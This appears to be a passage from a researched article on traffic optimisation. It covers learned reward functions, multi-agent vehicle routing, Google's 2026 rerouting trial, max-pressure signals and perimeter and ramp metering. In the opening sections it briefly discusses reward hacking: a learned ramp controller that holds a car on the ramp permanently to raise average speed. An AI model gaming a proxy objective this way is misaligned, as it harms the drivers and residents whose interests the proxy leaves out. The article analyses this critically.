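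The penalty also doesn't add a missing cost to the objective. Its guarantee covers only goals that correlate positively with the proxy. People living beside a highway may prefer slower traffic because it is quieter, so average speed would correlate negatively with what they want. The penalty would keep the controller close to ordinary driving, including the noise it already makes.

### When holding a car is part of the goal

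Another approach is to write a better reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a way to do this without test drives, which is useful where a badly trained controller could hurt people.

First, two large language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a conversation to produce a short list of things to measure, such as average speed or hard braking. A program then makes up pairs of outcomes, for example one with faster traffic and another with gentler braking. A person or a language model picks the better outcome in each pair, and the program uses these choices to decide how much weight to give each measurement. The experiments used only a known reward function or a language model to make the choices, so they didn't test whether people can choose sensibly between made-up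 outcomes.

To test the learned reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 simulated drives by that reward and by the intended goal. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. The table shows the scores for a reward learned from a language model's choices and for one that a language model wrote directly. Both methods used the same description, which is one that a careful stakeholder might write.

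| Intended goal | New method | Reward written directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed alone | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | −0.03 | 0.27 |

The method did better in pandemic and diabetes simulations, but in the traffic simulation it captured only the simple goal. A more detailed description raised its score on the harder goal to just 0.20.

The simple goal in this study is the average speed of all vehicles, which Pan and colleagues had treated as a faulty proxy. If average speed is the goal, a controller that blocks the ramp is not reward hacking. In describing this goal, the stakeholder even accepts that one automated vehicle may "wait a moment on the ramp" if this prevents a jam on the highway, but also asks to avoid situations where cars are stuck or crawling along. A controller that held a car on the ramp permanently would satisfy the average-speed goal but violate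 the description. The score of 0.95 measures agreement with average speed, so it can't show this conflict.

A language model wrote the description from a summary of the goal, so it isn't evidence of what any real stakeholder would accept. But the description separates holding a car for a minute from holding it forever, a difference that average speed doesn't capture, and a designer has to decide where to set the limit between them.

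The ranking test can also miss a reward that fails once a controller optimises it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train new controllers on the learned rewards, partly because training takes a lot of computation. They checked whether each reward agreed with the goal on drives recorded while a controller was learning the goal itself. In the ramp case, average speed had also agreed with commute time on ordinary drives, but it stopped agreeing when a controller optimised average speed.

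Gilbert and colleagues propose a safeguard that relies on people instead of a formula. Designers would publish a document stating what a system optimises, which alternatives they considered and what they expect to happen, and would update it after the system is in use. One of the paper's sample documents covers a traffic controller built with Flow. Such a document can't stop a controller from blocking a ramp, but if it stated the longest acceptable wait, an outsider could check whether drivers waited longer.

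### Several learning cars on two routes

In the merge simulation, a single policy drove all the automated cars. If each car learns separately, its best choice keeps changing as the others learn. Psarou, Akman and colleagues tested this in SUMO with 22 cars that made the same trip every day by one of two routes (*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, 2025).

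Unlike in the earlier two-road example, the best plan is to put all the cars on one road. Cars on the shorter route have to give way to cars on the longer one. The average trip lasts 53.1 seconds when all 22 cars take the shorter route and 65.9 seconds when they all take the longer one. Both patterns are user equilibria. A driver who switched alone to the shorter route would presumably lose more time giving way to the other 21 cars than the shorter distance saved.

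Psarou and colleagues started with every driver on the shorter route and replaced one of them with a learning car, which soon settled on the shorter route too. They then replaced ten drivers and tried seven standard learning methods. With five of the methods, the learning cars were still choosing routes almost at random after about 8,000 simulated days. The average trip took between 67 and 72 seconds, longer than if all 22 cars had taken the longer route. The human drivers' trips went from 53.1 seconds to between 66 and 72, although the drivers hadn't changed their behaviour.

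The other two methods brought the average down to 54.0 and 57.4 seconds, but only after thousands of simulated days and with human drivers who kept the same routes. When Psarou and colleagues let those drivers switch routes in response to delays, the two methods ended with averages of 70.1 and 72.3 seconds. Some of the weaker methods had trouble with as few as three to five learning cars.

Each car's reward was its own travel time, measured correctly, and the best pattern was also the fastest for each driver, so this wasn't reward hacking. The cars failed to learn that pattern together. Training them in simulation first would spare real commuters the 22 years, but Psarou and colleagues argue that existing simulators don't reproduce human route choices well enough. Their own test was easier than reality because every car left at the same time each day, but it was also unusually harsh because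 mixing the routes made cars wait for each other. On ordinary parallel roads, a rough half-and-half split might do little damage.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers' trips can also get longer in larger simulations when learning cars each minimise their own travel time. It uses the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. It proposes including a car's marginal cost to other drivers in its reward. That cost is difficult to calculate because there are too many combinations of routes to simulate. For example, 1,000 cars with four possible routes each have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The researchers sampled 800,000 and used them to identify the vehicles whose choices mattered most.

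In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), a car's reward has separate weights for its own travel time, the average for its group, the average for other groups and the average for all traffic. These weights determine how much the reward counts other people's delay. One setting, labelled "malicious", rewards a car only for delaying the other group. A company running a fleet of automated taxis would have no reason to choose that setting, but it might well put all the weight on its own group, which would again leave human drivers' delays out of the objective.

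## Google's trial of rerouting drivers in ten US cities

In 2026 Google published a test on real drivers, who, unlike simulated cars, can ignore the route a program gives them. Its researchers call it the first large test of its kind. *The power of collaboration* (2026), by the Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh, describes how Google Maps steered some trips away from congested roads on alternate days for six months. The full study, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, appeared in the journal Nature Cities. Alexandre Bayen, one of its co-authors, had earlier suggested that apps spread drivers over different routes. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, lists the cities as Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Philadelphia, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle.

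The idea was at least ten years old. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) describes a study of rush-hour traffic in Boston, San Francisco, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. The study found that total travel time would fall if some drivers accepted routes a few minutes longer, but that this would take a lot of coordination.

### A penalty on congested roads

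In each city, the team chose about 100 road segments that regularly formed bottlenecks or carried heavy traffic at peak hours. On treatment days, the routing program added a penalty to these segments. It then recommended a different route for a trip through one of them if an alternative had a similar travel time and used similar types of road. Google changed its recommendations for under 2 per cent of the trips that it observed.

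Suppose a highway route takes 20 minutes and the program adds a one-minute penalty for its bottleneck, ranking the route as if it took 21 minutes. The program recommends a driver's best alternative if it takes 20.5 minutes, but keeps the driver on the highway if it takes 25. Because the penalty is one minute, nobody gets a route that the program expects to be more than a minute slower.

The penalty works like a toll for the delay a driver causes others, although drivers pay no money. It is less precise than a penalty equal to the exact delay each additional driver causes, which would rise and fall with the traffic. If the program added the same minute on a morning when the highway was clear, it would slow the diverted drivers and help almost nobody.

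### Comparing days instead of drivers

Developers usually test a change to an app with an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with everyone else. This can give the wrong answer when drivers share a road. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a highway that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, so each trip takes 20 minutes. An app moves 20 randomly chosen drivers to another road, which takes 20.5 minutes.

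| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trip of each diverted driver | 20 min | 20.5 min |
| Trip of each remaining driver | 20 min | 19.8 min |
| Total for all 1,000 drivers | 20,000 min | 19,814 min |

The new routing shortens the average trip by 11 seconds, but in an A/B test it appears to lengthen trips by 42 seconds. Drivers given the new routing average 20.5 minutes, compared with 19.8 for the comparison group. This comparison hides the improvement because drivers in the comparison group also benefit from the emptier highway.

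*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) reports that Netflix made the same mistake with video traffic. The company limited the data rate of its videos during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce congestion on the internet, and later tried to measure the effect with an A/B test. Videos with the limit seemed to download 5 per cent more slowly than those without it. The researchers then used two nearly identical network links that were congested every evening. They limited 95 per cent of the videos on one link and 5 per cent on the other. The limited videos again looked slightly worse than the unlimited ones on the same link. But the limited videos on the first link downloaded 12 per cent faster than the unlimited ones on the second, because the first link was less congested.

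Few cities are alike enough to compare with each other, so Google compared each city with itself on other days. This is called a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a new pricing rule by switching a whole city between the old rule and the new one, so that all the drivers who affect each other are under the same rule at the same time. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict daily alternation also puts Mondays under the altered routing one week and normal routing the next.

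The trial's design also covers drivers who don't use Google Maps, whom Arora and colleagues had left out when they calculated savings for Salt Lake City. If diverted cars had slowed down a driver without the app, that would have lowered the measured speed.

One source of error in a switchback is carryover, which occurs when yesterday's treatment still affects today's traffic. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding data from a period after each switch. Daily alternation makes this less necessary because most queues clear overnight, but habits last longer. A commuter who discovers a pleasant route on Tuesday may take it again on Wednesday, when the app is back to normal. Such habits make traffic on treated and untreated days more alike, so the trial understates the effect.

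The number of trips also makes the results look more precise than they are. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a test that covers 20,000 ride requests but changes the price in blocks of 1,000, so it provides only 20 independent assignments. Google's researchers collected data on weekdays, and six months has about 130 of them, so each city had about 65 days under each condition, however many trips people made.

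Suppose the average speed on a set of roads varies by 5 per cent between otherwise similar days. The difference between two averages of 65 days each then has a standard error, its typical error from chance alone, of

5 × √(2/65) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

and pooling ten such cities reduces this to about 0.3. An improvement of 2 per cent would be unmistakable in the pooled data, but one of 0.35 per cent would be hard to tell from zero. Averages over many roads probably vary less than this from day to day, which would help. Google's team also used a hierarchical model, in which the estimate for one city or hour draws on the data from the others. This makes the estimates steadier, but it also means that the figure for a single city depends partly on what happened elsewhere.

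### Small gains in speed

The results below are medians or averages across the cities, except for the Los Angeles result. The Los Angeles and travel-time figures come from an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

| Measure | Change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | up about 2% |
| Speed on targeted highways in Los Angeles | up about 4.6% |
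| Speed on all affected segments | up about 0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | up about 0.5% |
| Fuel use per distance on targeted segments | down 0.5–1.0% |
| Travel time | down about 0.7% |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic, so 0.35 per cent is the better measure of whether the trial helped overall, though it is also the less certain figure. Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, but they show the uncertainty in charts, without numerical ranges. They describe the estimates for all affected segments as "more diffuse but still positive". The results are good evidence that the targeted roads sped up and weaker evidence of a gain across the wider network.

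A 0.35 per cent increase in speed shortens a 30-minute trip by about 6 seconds, or about 1,700 hours across a million such trips. That increase reduces the travel time of a given trip by only about 0.35 per cent, so the 0.7 per cent cut in travel time is too large to be the average over the same set of roads. It may refer to a smaller group of trips or roads.

The SFGate article contrasts the 4.6 per cent rise in Los Angeles with a rise of 0.5 per cent in most other cities. That exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is for the targeted highways and the second seems to be Google's peak-hour result for all affected segments. It is fairer to compare Los Angeles with the 2 per cent gain on targeted segments in general, and its gain is still more than twice as large.

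Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who did not take part in the study, says that rerouting a few vehicles makes a noticeable difference when a busy road is on the verge of a long delay. This explanation fits highways well. Suppose a highway can carry 2,000 cars an hour and 2,040 arrive each hour. After two hours, 80 cars are waiting, and the last driver faces a wait of 2.4 minutes. Diverting 2 per cent of the arrivals removes the queue. If 2,200 cars arrive each hour over the same two hours, the last driver waits 12 minutes, and diverting 2 per cent shortens this only to about 9.4 minutes. The real diversions may have been larger than 2 per cent on the targeted roads, because the published figure is a share of all observed trips, many of which never went near a targeted segment.

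### Two figures for carbon dioxide

SFGate reports a saving of about 1,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons per city per year. If SFGate's figure is the total for all ten cities, the saving is about 100 tonnes per city, and Arora and Kreidieh's figure is at least 20 times higher.

The smaller figure, 1,000 tonnes, is probably a rough estimate for one city, and larger cities could save several times as much, but neither account shows the calculation. SFGate's comparison implies about 5 tonnes a year per vehicle, so a city with a million vehicles emits 5 million tonnes. If the 100 targeted segments account for 5 per cent of that, a cut of 0.5 to 1.0 per cent saves between 1,250 and 2,500 tonnes. To save only 100 tonnes, the city's worst bottlenecks would have to account for less than half a per cent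 of its emissions, which seems too low. In a city of a million vehicles, 1,000 tonnes is 0.02 per cent of traffic emissions and 5,000 tonnes is 0.1 per cent. Bayen acknowledges that the saving is small but says it would add up if such efforts lasted for years.

Fuel use per distance can also fall while total fuel use rises. Two routes with similar travel times may differ in length, for example when a driver goes round a city instead of through it. Suppose 100 cars each drive 10 miles, and an app moves two of them to a route of 11 miles. The total distance rises by 0.2 per cent, so average fuel use per mile across all 100 cars has to fall by more than about 0.2 per cent to save any fuel. The published cut of 0.5 to 1.0 per cent applies only to the targeted segments. Whether total emissions fell depends on how much of the driving took place on those segments and how much farther the diverted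 drivers travelled.

### Where the traffic went in Atlanta

Google's map of Atlanta shows traffic leaving the central highway and spreading over many roads, most of them on the edge of the region. A small number of very busy segments lost vehicles, and a larger number gained a few each. Cornacchia and colleagues found the opposite in their simulations, where traffic concentrated on fewer roads when most drivers followed an app. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outer roads maintained higher average speeds even though they carried more vehicles.

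The requirement for similar road types makes it less likely that the trial repeated what happened in Leonia. An app that follows this rule should move a highway trip to another highway, not onto a residential street. But two main roads can be of the same type even if one runs past warehouses and the other past a school.

The published results do not cover noise, crashes or how many people breathe the exhaust. Suppose an app takes 40 cars an hour off a highway with 100 homes beside it and adds 10 cars an hour to each of four outer roads. If each outer road has 60 homes, cars pass homes 4,000 fewer times an hour on the highway and 2,400 more times on the outer roads, so residents as a group are better off. If each outer road has 150 homes, the increase is 6,000 and residents as a group are worse off. Speed and fuel use could be the same in both cases. A city with traffic counts and a map of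 where people live could do this calculation for the real trial.

Arora and Kreidieh conclude that such coordination can "benefit all road users", but their averages do not show this. Average speed can rise even if trips get slower for some diverted drivers and for people who already used the outer roads. Any delays from diversion would also fall repeatedly on the same commuters, because the team fixed the list of targeted segments in advance. Someone whose usual route crossed one of them could have received the alternative route every other working day for six months.

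The trial does not fully settle whether drivers would knowingly take a slower route for the common good. Enough drivers followed the altered recommendations to raise speeds, but the alternative routes took about as long as the usual ones. A driver who sees that the highway would save five minutes has a much stronger reason to ignore the app or switch to another.

### Induced demand

When driving gets faster, people drive more, which researchers call induced demand or induced travel. Most of the evidence comes from road building. NCST's *Increasing Highway Capacity Induces More Auto Travel* explains that the extra driving eventually erodes the initial gain in speed and raises greenhouse gas emissions. The extra driving includes longer trips and trips that people had put off because of traffic, according to *DfT review finds new roads generate more traffic undermining congestion benefits*,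 a Highways News article on a review for the British transport department. Research on 545 European cities found that 1 per cent more highway capacity leads to about 1 per cent more driving, City Observatory reports in *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*.

Bayen told SFGate that the trial was modest in scale because, if rerouting worked too well, more people would start driving and the benefit would disappear. He said the team "only operated at the margin", aiming for an improvement large enough to matter in total but too small for people to notice.

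This can be put into rough numbers. *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use* (2019) estimates that households drive about 0.45 per cent more when the time cost of driving falls by 1 per cent, though it notes that researchers do not agree on the size of this effect. Suppose rerouting first cuts travel time by 0.35 per cent, and every 1 per cent of extra driving lengthens trips by 0.5 per cent. If the cut that remains in the end is g per cent, driving grows by 0.45g per cent, and

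g = 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.45g

which gives about 0.29. The extra driving uses up 18 per cent of the time saved. On a more crowded network, where 1 per cent more driving lengthens trips by 2 per cent, g is about 0.18 and nearly half the saving disappears.

In this calculation, a smaller initial cut in travel time leads to fewer extra trips, but they cancel the same share of the benefit whether the cut is 0.35 per cent or 10 per cent. Bayen's argument therefore works only if people also ignore savings below some threshold. That is plausible for 6 seconds in half an hour, but some people are always undecided about a trip, and a slightly emptier road may be enough for a few of them to go.

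Extra driving can cancel the CO2 saving more easily than the time saving. With g at 0.29, people drive about 0.13 per cent more on the affected roads. If those roads carry half the traffic in a city of a million vehicles, the extra driving emits about 3,200 tonnes of CO2 a year, which is as large as the CO2 saving.

Google's trial could hardly have detected induced demand, the new trips people make when roads get faster. Drivers who use other apps can return to an emptier highway within minutes, so the results already include some of that response, but new trips build up over years. Streetsblog's *The science is clear more highways equals more traffic* (2017) reports that 1 per cent more highway capacity increases traffic by up to 0.68 per cent within one or two years and by 0.29 to 1.1 per cent after about five. People are unlikely to buy a car or take a more distant job because the roads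 are slightly faster every other day. Anyone who did would drive on both kinds of day, so the extra traffic would cancel out of the comparison. To measure induced demand, researchers would have to leave the altered routing on in some cities for years and compare them with similar cities without it.

### Consent and notice

One objection appears in the headline of Smith's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState. Readers on Hacker News asked whether Google had worked with city planners and whether any ethics board had reviewed the trial, as US rules require for much research on people. Google declined to comment when SFGate asked whether it had informed the cities or the rerouted drivers.

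One reader replied that the risk seemed low because the alternatives took about as long as the usual routes. Drivers could also ignore the advice, and navigation companies change their routing programs all the time without asking anyone. But people who open a navigation app generally assume that it chooses the best route for them. On treatment days, the app chose routes partly to benefit other drivers, and nothing on the screen showed this.

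Telling drivers which days were treatment days could have spoiled the experiment, because some would have changed their plans. Liu and Zhong call this anticipation, and it makes the results of a switchback misleading. Google could have avoided the problem by announcing the trial without its schedule and letting people opt out. It could also have told drivers afterwards which of their trips it had altered.

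Drivers could not have consented on behalf of the people living along the roads that received the diverted traffic. Local authorities could have represented those residents, but only if they knew about the trial. A city told in advance could also have counted vehicles and recorded crashes on those roads, which would have filled the largest gap in the results and provided a check independent of Google. The ten cities are large, but traffic diverted to the edge of a region can end up in a small municipality with little influence over navigation companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* describes French towns in that position, where traffic moved from main roads onto smaller ones not built for it. Google needs cities' cooperation to retime traffic signals because they own the signals, but it can change the routes it recommends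 without asking them.

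## Traffic signals that limit queues and waiting times

A city can make drivers stop at its traffic signals and choose for how long, while a navigation app can only advise them. A signal phase is a set of traffic movements that can safely happen at the same time, such as both directions of a main road. The signal controller sets the order of the phases and the length of each green. Where signals are close together, it also sets the delay between their greens, so that cars leaving one junction reach the next on green.

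The usual objective is low vehicle delay, few stops, or a mix of the two. It counts a full bus as one vehicle and leaves out people waiting to cross on foot. Because it is a total, it doesn't show how the delay is distributed, so a controller can score well while a few people wait a very long time.

### Three cars on a side street

A simple adaptive rule gives the green to whichever road holds the most cars. *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) reports that researchers often count every car on the approach to a signal, whether or not it is moving. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour use a main road and each takes 36 seconds to drive the approach. About 12 cars are on the approach at any moment, even if the light is green and none of them stops. Three cars on a side street must wait as long as the main road holds more than three. If one more car joins them every five minutes, the side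 street takes 50 minutes to reach 13 cars and get the green.

The rule makes even total delay worse. Stopping the main road for 20 seconds would add about 100 seconds of waiting in total for its drivers, if they then leave at one car a second. The three side-street drivers together wait 180 seconds every minute. The rule doesn't account for this because it is based on the number of cars, not on how long they have waited.

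Engineers prevent excessive waits with limits that apply whatever the traffic counts are. With a minimum green, the controller serves the phases in a fixed order and gives each one at least a few seconds in every cycle, or full round of phases, but it can divide the remaining green by need. With a maximum red, the order can vary, but a phase that has waited for, say, 90 seconds goes next. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a cap on the time between greens shortened the excessive waits on quiet approaches and caused less delay than a fixed order did.

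Pedestrians need a longer minimum green time than cars. Three cars clear a stop line in about 8 seconds, but someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 15 seconds to cross an 18-metre road. People usually cross the main road while the side street has a green light, so that light has to stay green for at least 15 seconds whenever somebody is waiting to cross.

These limits reduce capacity because no traffic moves while the signal changes. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues, each change takes five seconds of yellow and red. With four phases, a 60-second cycle leaves 40 seconds of green (67 per cent of the cycle), and a 120-second cycle leaves 100 seconds (83 per cent). The shorter cycle reduces the longest wait but lets fewer cars through.

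### SCOOT and SCATS

Two long-established adaptive systems, SCOOT from Britain and SCATS from Australia, start from a coordinated timing plan and keep adjusting it. Detectors in the road send traffic data to a computer that covers many junctions and sends new settings back to their signals. SCOOT estimates how making the next change of lights a few seconds earlier or later would affect queues, and picks the better option. SCATS measures how fully traffic used each green and moves time to the busier phases.

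Adjusting green times in small steps keeps neighbouring signals coordinated and stops the system from overreacting to one unusual minute. Moving only a fraction of the fifty travellers at a time stopped them from flipping between two roads in much the same way. But small steps also make the system slow to respond. Suppose it can move four seconds of green per 100-second cycle. If a stadium empties and the main road suddenly needs 20 seconds more, the adjustment takes five cycles, or more than eight minutes.

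Al Asif and colleagues note that central control also needs more communication and computing as the network grows, and that one central failure can disrupt coordination across a large area. These problems led researchers to look for a rule that each junction could apply by itself.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control came from radio networks. Tassiulas and Ephremides published it in 1992 as a way to decide which radio links should transmit waiting data, and two research groups adapted it to networks of traffic signals in 2012 and 2013. For each movement through a junction, the controller calculates

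pressure = flow rate × (upstream queue − downstream queue)

The flow rate is the number of cars that can pass per second of green. The upstream queue is the cars waiting to make the movement, and the downstream queue is the cars already on the road they will enter. If drivers then split between several queues, the downstream figure is the average of those queues, weighted by the share of drivers joining each. For example, if half will join a queue of 26 cars and half a queue of 10, the figure is 18. The controller adds up the pressures of the movements in each phase, gives green to the phase with the highest total, and repeats this every few seconds.

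Suppose two roads cross and have the same flow rate.

| Road | Upstream queue | Downstream queue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Side road | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The side road goes first, although its queue is less than half as long as the main road's. Cars from the main road would only join another queue, while those on the side road have a clear way ahead. If the main road could let cars through five times as fast, its pressure would be 10, compared with 8 for the side road, and it would go first.

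The difference between the queues matters because the proof uses the sum of the squares of all the queues in the network, which gives long queues extra weight. Moving one car from the queue of 20 to the queue of 18 changes 20² + 18² = 724 into 19² + 19² = 722, a fall of 2. Moving one from the queue of 8 to the empty road changes 64 into 49 + 1 = 50, a fall of 14. Choosing the highest pressure reduces this sum by roughly as much as the controller can, and when queues are long the sum falls on average.

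The resulting theorem is that max-pressure control can serve any traffic that some signal timing could serve, without a forecast of how much will arrive. Suppose two crossing roads can each discharge 1,800 cars an hour on green, and no time is lost when the signals change. If 1,000 cars an hour arrive on one road and 700 on the other, max-pressure keeps the average number of cars in the network below some fixed limit. If 1,000 and 900 arrive, the queues grow without end under any controller. As Levin points out, the theorem does not cover how well max-pressure performs in that case.

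Max-pressure control does not cap any driver's wait, because its limit applies to a long-run average over the whole network. If the main road has 12 cars before the signal and 2 after it, the difference is 10. Three cars waiting on the side street can't match that difference, so they stay where they are. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of controllers for the SUMO simulator, includes versions of max-pressure with strict and flexible phase orders, and settings for the longest green and the longest cycle.

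The original theorem also relies on a simplified model of traffic:

- A car that passes a signal reaches the next queue within one time step.
- Every road has room for any number of cars.
- Each turning movement has its own queue, so a car waiting to turn left never blocks one going straight on.
- A fixed share of drivers makes each turn, whatever the signals do.

Levin writes that nobody yet knows whether the guarantee holds in real traffic. The assumption about turns looks especially weak where many drivers use live navigation. In an opinion piece in Traffic Technology Today (2025), the transport consultant Nick Reed warns that rerouting by apps can keep changing the traffic patterns a city's signal system is trying to adapt to. Al Asif and colleagues cite a small model, with two signals and four routes, in which drivers choose routes by travel time. In that model, counting the downstream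 queue increased the delay at one junction and did not reduce it at the other. The model is too small to represent a city, but it shows that a rule can lose its advantage when drivers respond to it, as happened to the engineer who kept retiming a signal to suit the latest flows.

### Roads that fill up

Suppose a short road between two junctions is full with 20 cars, and 40 more are waiting to enter it. On the crossing road, 8 cars are waiting with an empty road ahead. Plain max-pressure subtracts the queue ahead from the queue waiting, which gives 20 for the first group and 8 for the second, so it gives the green to the 40 cars. The 8 cars wait at red, and none of the 40 can move until the next signal lets the short road drain.

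One remedy is to give a movement no pressure when the road ahead is full. Another is to measure each queue as a fraction of the room available. If the 40 cars are on a road with room for 100, the difference becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the crossing road gets the green light. When traffic is light, though, fractions give small roads more green time than they need, because one car on a road with room for 10 counts as 0.1, twice as much as 5 cars on a road with room for 100. Al Asif and colleagues describe a formula that avoids this by weighting each additional car equally on nearly empty roads and more heavily as a road fills.

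A more detailed version weights cars by position. A car near the stop line adds more to the upstream figure than one far back, and a car that has just entered the next road adds more to the downstream figure than one about to leave it. In a comparison of six methods on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, this version caused the least delay in most settings but needed the most data. Al Asif and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general ranking. Even with good data, a controller can choose badly if it averages across lanes. When one turning lane ahead is jammed and the others are empty, the average looks acceptable, so the signal turns green and the first driver who needs the jammed lane blocks everyone behind.

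The position-based version still has a proof for roads of limited length, but the proof assumes that the roads leading into the network have unlimited room, so cars that don't fit inside can wait there.

### Holding cars at the edge of a district

Some cities deliberately make cars wait at the edge. Loder, Ambühl and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding traffic capacity of urban networks* that a city's road network becomes congested once it holds a critical number of vehicles. Beyond that number, more cars reduce traffic flow because queues reach back through junctions and block drivers going elsewhere. Adaptive signals generally become less efficient under these conditions, according to *Traffic-responsive signals combined with perimeter control*.

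Suppose cars in a district complete 10,000 trips an hour when 5,000 are inside, but only 6,400 when 8,000 are inside. The average car spends 30 minutes there in the first case and 75 in the second. If signals at the edge hold the extra 3,000 cars outside and admit 10,000 an hour, even the last driver in line saves time, waiting 18 minutes and then spending 30 inside, for a total of 48 minutes instead of 75.

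But 3,000 waiting cars, at 7 metres each, take up 21 kilometres of road, or about a kilometre at each of 20 entrances. If those queues block junctions outside the district, drivers who never meant to enter it will wait too.

Zurich uses signals on its main approach roads to meter the inflow so that traffic inside the city keeps moving, according to Stadt Zürich, the city administration. Gizmodo's *Zurich Installed 4,500 Street Sensors to Count Every Car in the City* describes a system that holds cars back until congestion eases. Detector data from the whole city, published in 2018, suggest that the metering works well, but the comparison is between the controlled area and its surroundings, so it can't show how the same streets would have performed without metering.

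In *Anhörung der Gemeinden gemäss kantonaler Signalisationsverordnung*, a question to the cantonal government, the local politicians Bender and Te (2022) complained that the metering moves the jam into the suburbs and floods them with traffic, and that the signals often seem to hold back more cars than necessary. This is a complaint rather than a traffic count, but it fits the way the system works. Drivers who start their trip inside the district never join the queue at its edge, while people who live beside an approach road get the noise and exhaust of cars that would otherwise stand in the centre. New York also holds down the number of cars in its centre, but it does so by charging drivers to enter, which raises money, whereas queues take up drivers' time and raise none.

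In *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms*, Riehl, Künstler and colleagues (2026) say Zurich is the only city to have put such a scheme into practice, and only in a preliminary form. They simulated one for San Francisco's Financial District, with 46 signals and more than 125,000 trips a day. Their controller compares the number of cars in a zone with a target after every 90-second cycle. For every ten cars above the target, it cuts the share of the cycle in which cars may enter by about 7 percentage points. The share never falls below 20 per cent, so every entrance gets at least 18 seconds of green per cycle.

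With this control, average flow rose from 581 to 662 vehicles an hour and average speed from 25.8 to 30.1 kilometres an hour, but the queues at the edge got slightly longer. Riehl and colleagues then kept the total green time for entering traffic the same and divided it according to the queues. Suppose three entrances need 20, 40 and 120 seconds to clear their queues, and 90 seconds are available. An equal split gives each entrance 30 seconds. A proportional split gives them 10, 20 and 60. A "max-min" split gives the first entrance the full 20 seconds it needs and divides the rest equally, so the other two get 35 each. The table shows averages over three zones.

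| Control at the edge | Average queue | Longest queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 cars | 25.8 cars |
| Same green share at every entrance | 4.6 | 26.4 |
| Proportional to the queues | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Max-min | 4.3 | 24.5 |

Sharing green time between the entrances removed the increase in queues and kept the gain in flow. The differences are small, and one of the three zones hardly changed. Still, they suggest that fairness between entrances need not make things much worse for drivers. The study measures only drivers' queues and delays, so it doesn't show whether the people beside those entrances are better off.

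Metering can also delay buses, because a bus from the suburbs may have to pass the queue held at the signals. *Perimeter Control as an Alternative to Dedicated Bus Lanes* examines whether metering can keep buses moving without taking a lane from cars. The city of Winterthur, near Zurich, says the goal of a metering plan there is to admit only as much traffic as the centre can handle without delaying buses.

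### Ramp meters and the queue override

A ramp meter limits how fast cars enter a highway, as the edge signals do for a district, usually by letting one or two cars go at a time. A controller measures how crowded the highway is just past the merge. It releases cars more slowly when the highway is too full and faster when there is room.

Suppose the highway can carry 6,000 cars an hour, 5,500 are already on it, and another 900 an hour arrive at the ramp. The meter releases 500 an hour, so the ramp queue grows by 400 an hour. A ramp with room for 40 cars fills in 6 minutes, and the queue then backs up into the local street, where it blocks people who aren't going to the highway. An objective based on highway speed would leave out the delays on both the ramp and the street.

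Ramp meters usually limit queues with a queue override. When a detector near the top of the ramp registers cars standing on it, the meter switches to a faster release rate, regardless of conditions on the highway. If 900 cars an hour arrive and the override releases 1,200, the queue shrinks by 10 cars in 2 minutes. The meter then returns to 500 cars an hour, and the queue regains those 10 cars in a minute and a half. Over those three and a half minutes, the ramp releases an average of 900 cars an hour, the same rate at which they arrive.

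The override therefore protects the street but removes most of the meter's control over the highway. Once the ramp is full, the meter can hold back about 40 cars in total, and the remaining excess of 400 cars an hour queues on the highway. Engineers who want more control have to build longer ramps, or start metering at several upstream ramps before any of them fills.

A designer can also include the queue in the objective, as in the learned meter whose reward falls as its ramp queue grows. This limits the queue less strictly than an override does, because enough extra speed on the highway can outweigh the penalty. The learned controller that stopped a car on a ramp permanently had neither a queue penalty nor an override.

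### AI signal timing in 2025 and 2026

Google's Green Light applies AI to fixed signal timing plans. According to heise's *Traffic control*, it models each junction from Google Maps data, including how long cars drive and stop there, and needs no new sensors in the road. It recommends changes such as moving a few seconds of green time or coordinating two neighbouring signals. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, which covers a five-junction test in Seattle, says the software won't replace traffic engineers yet. Engineers can therefore reject a plan that leaves pedestrians too little time to cross.

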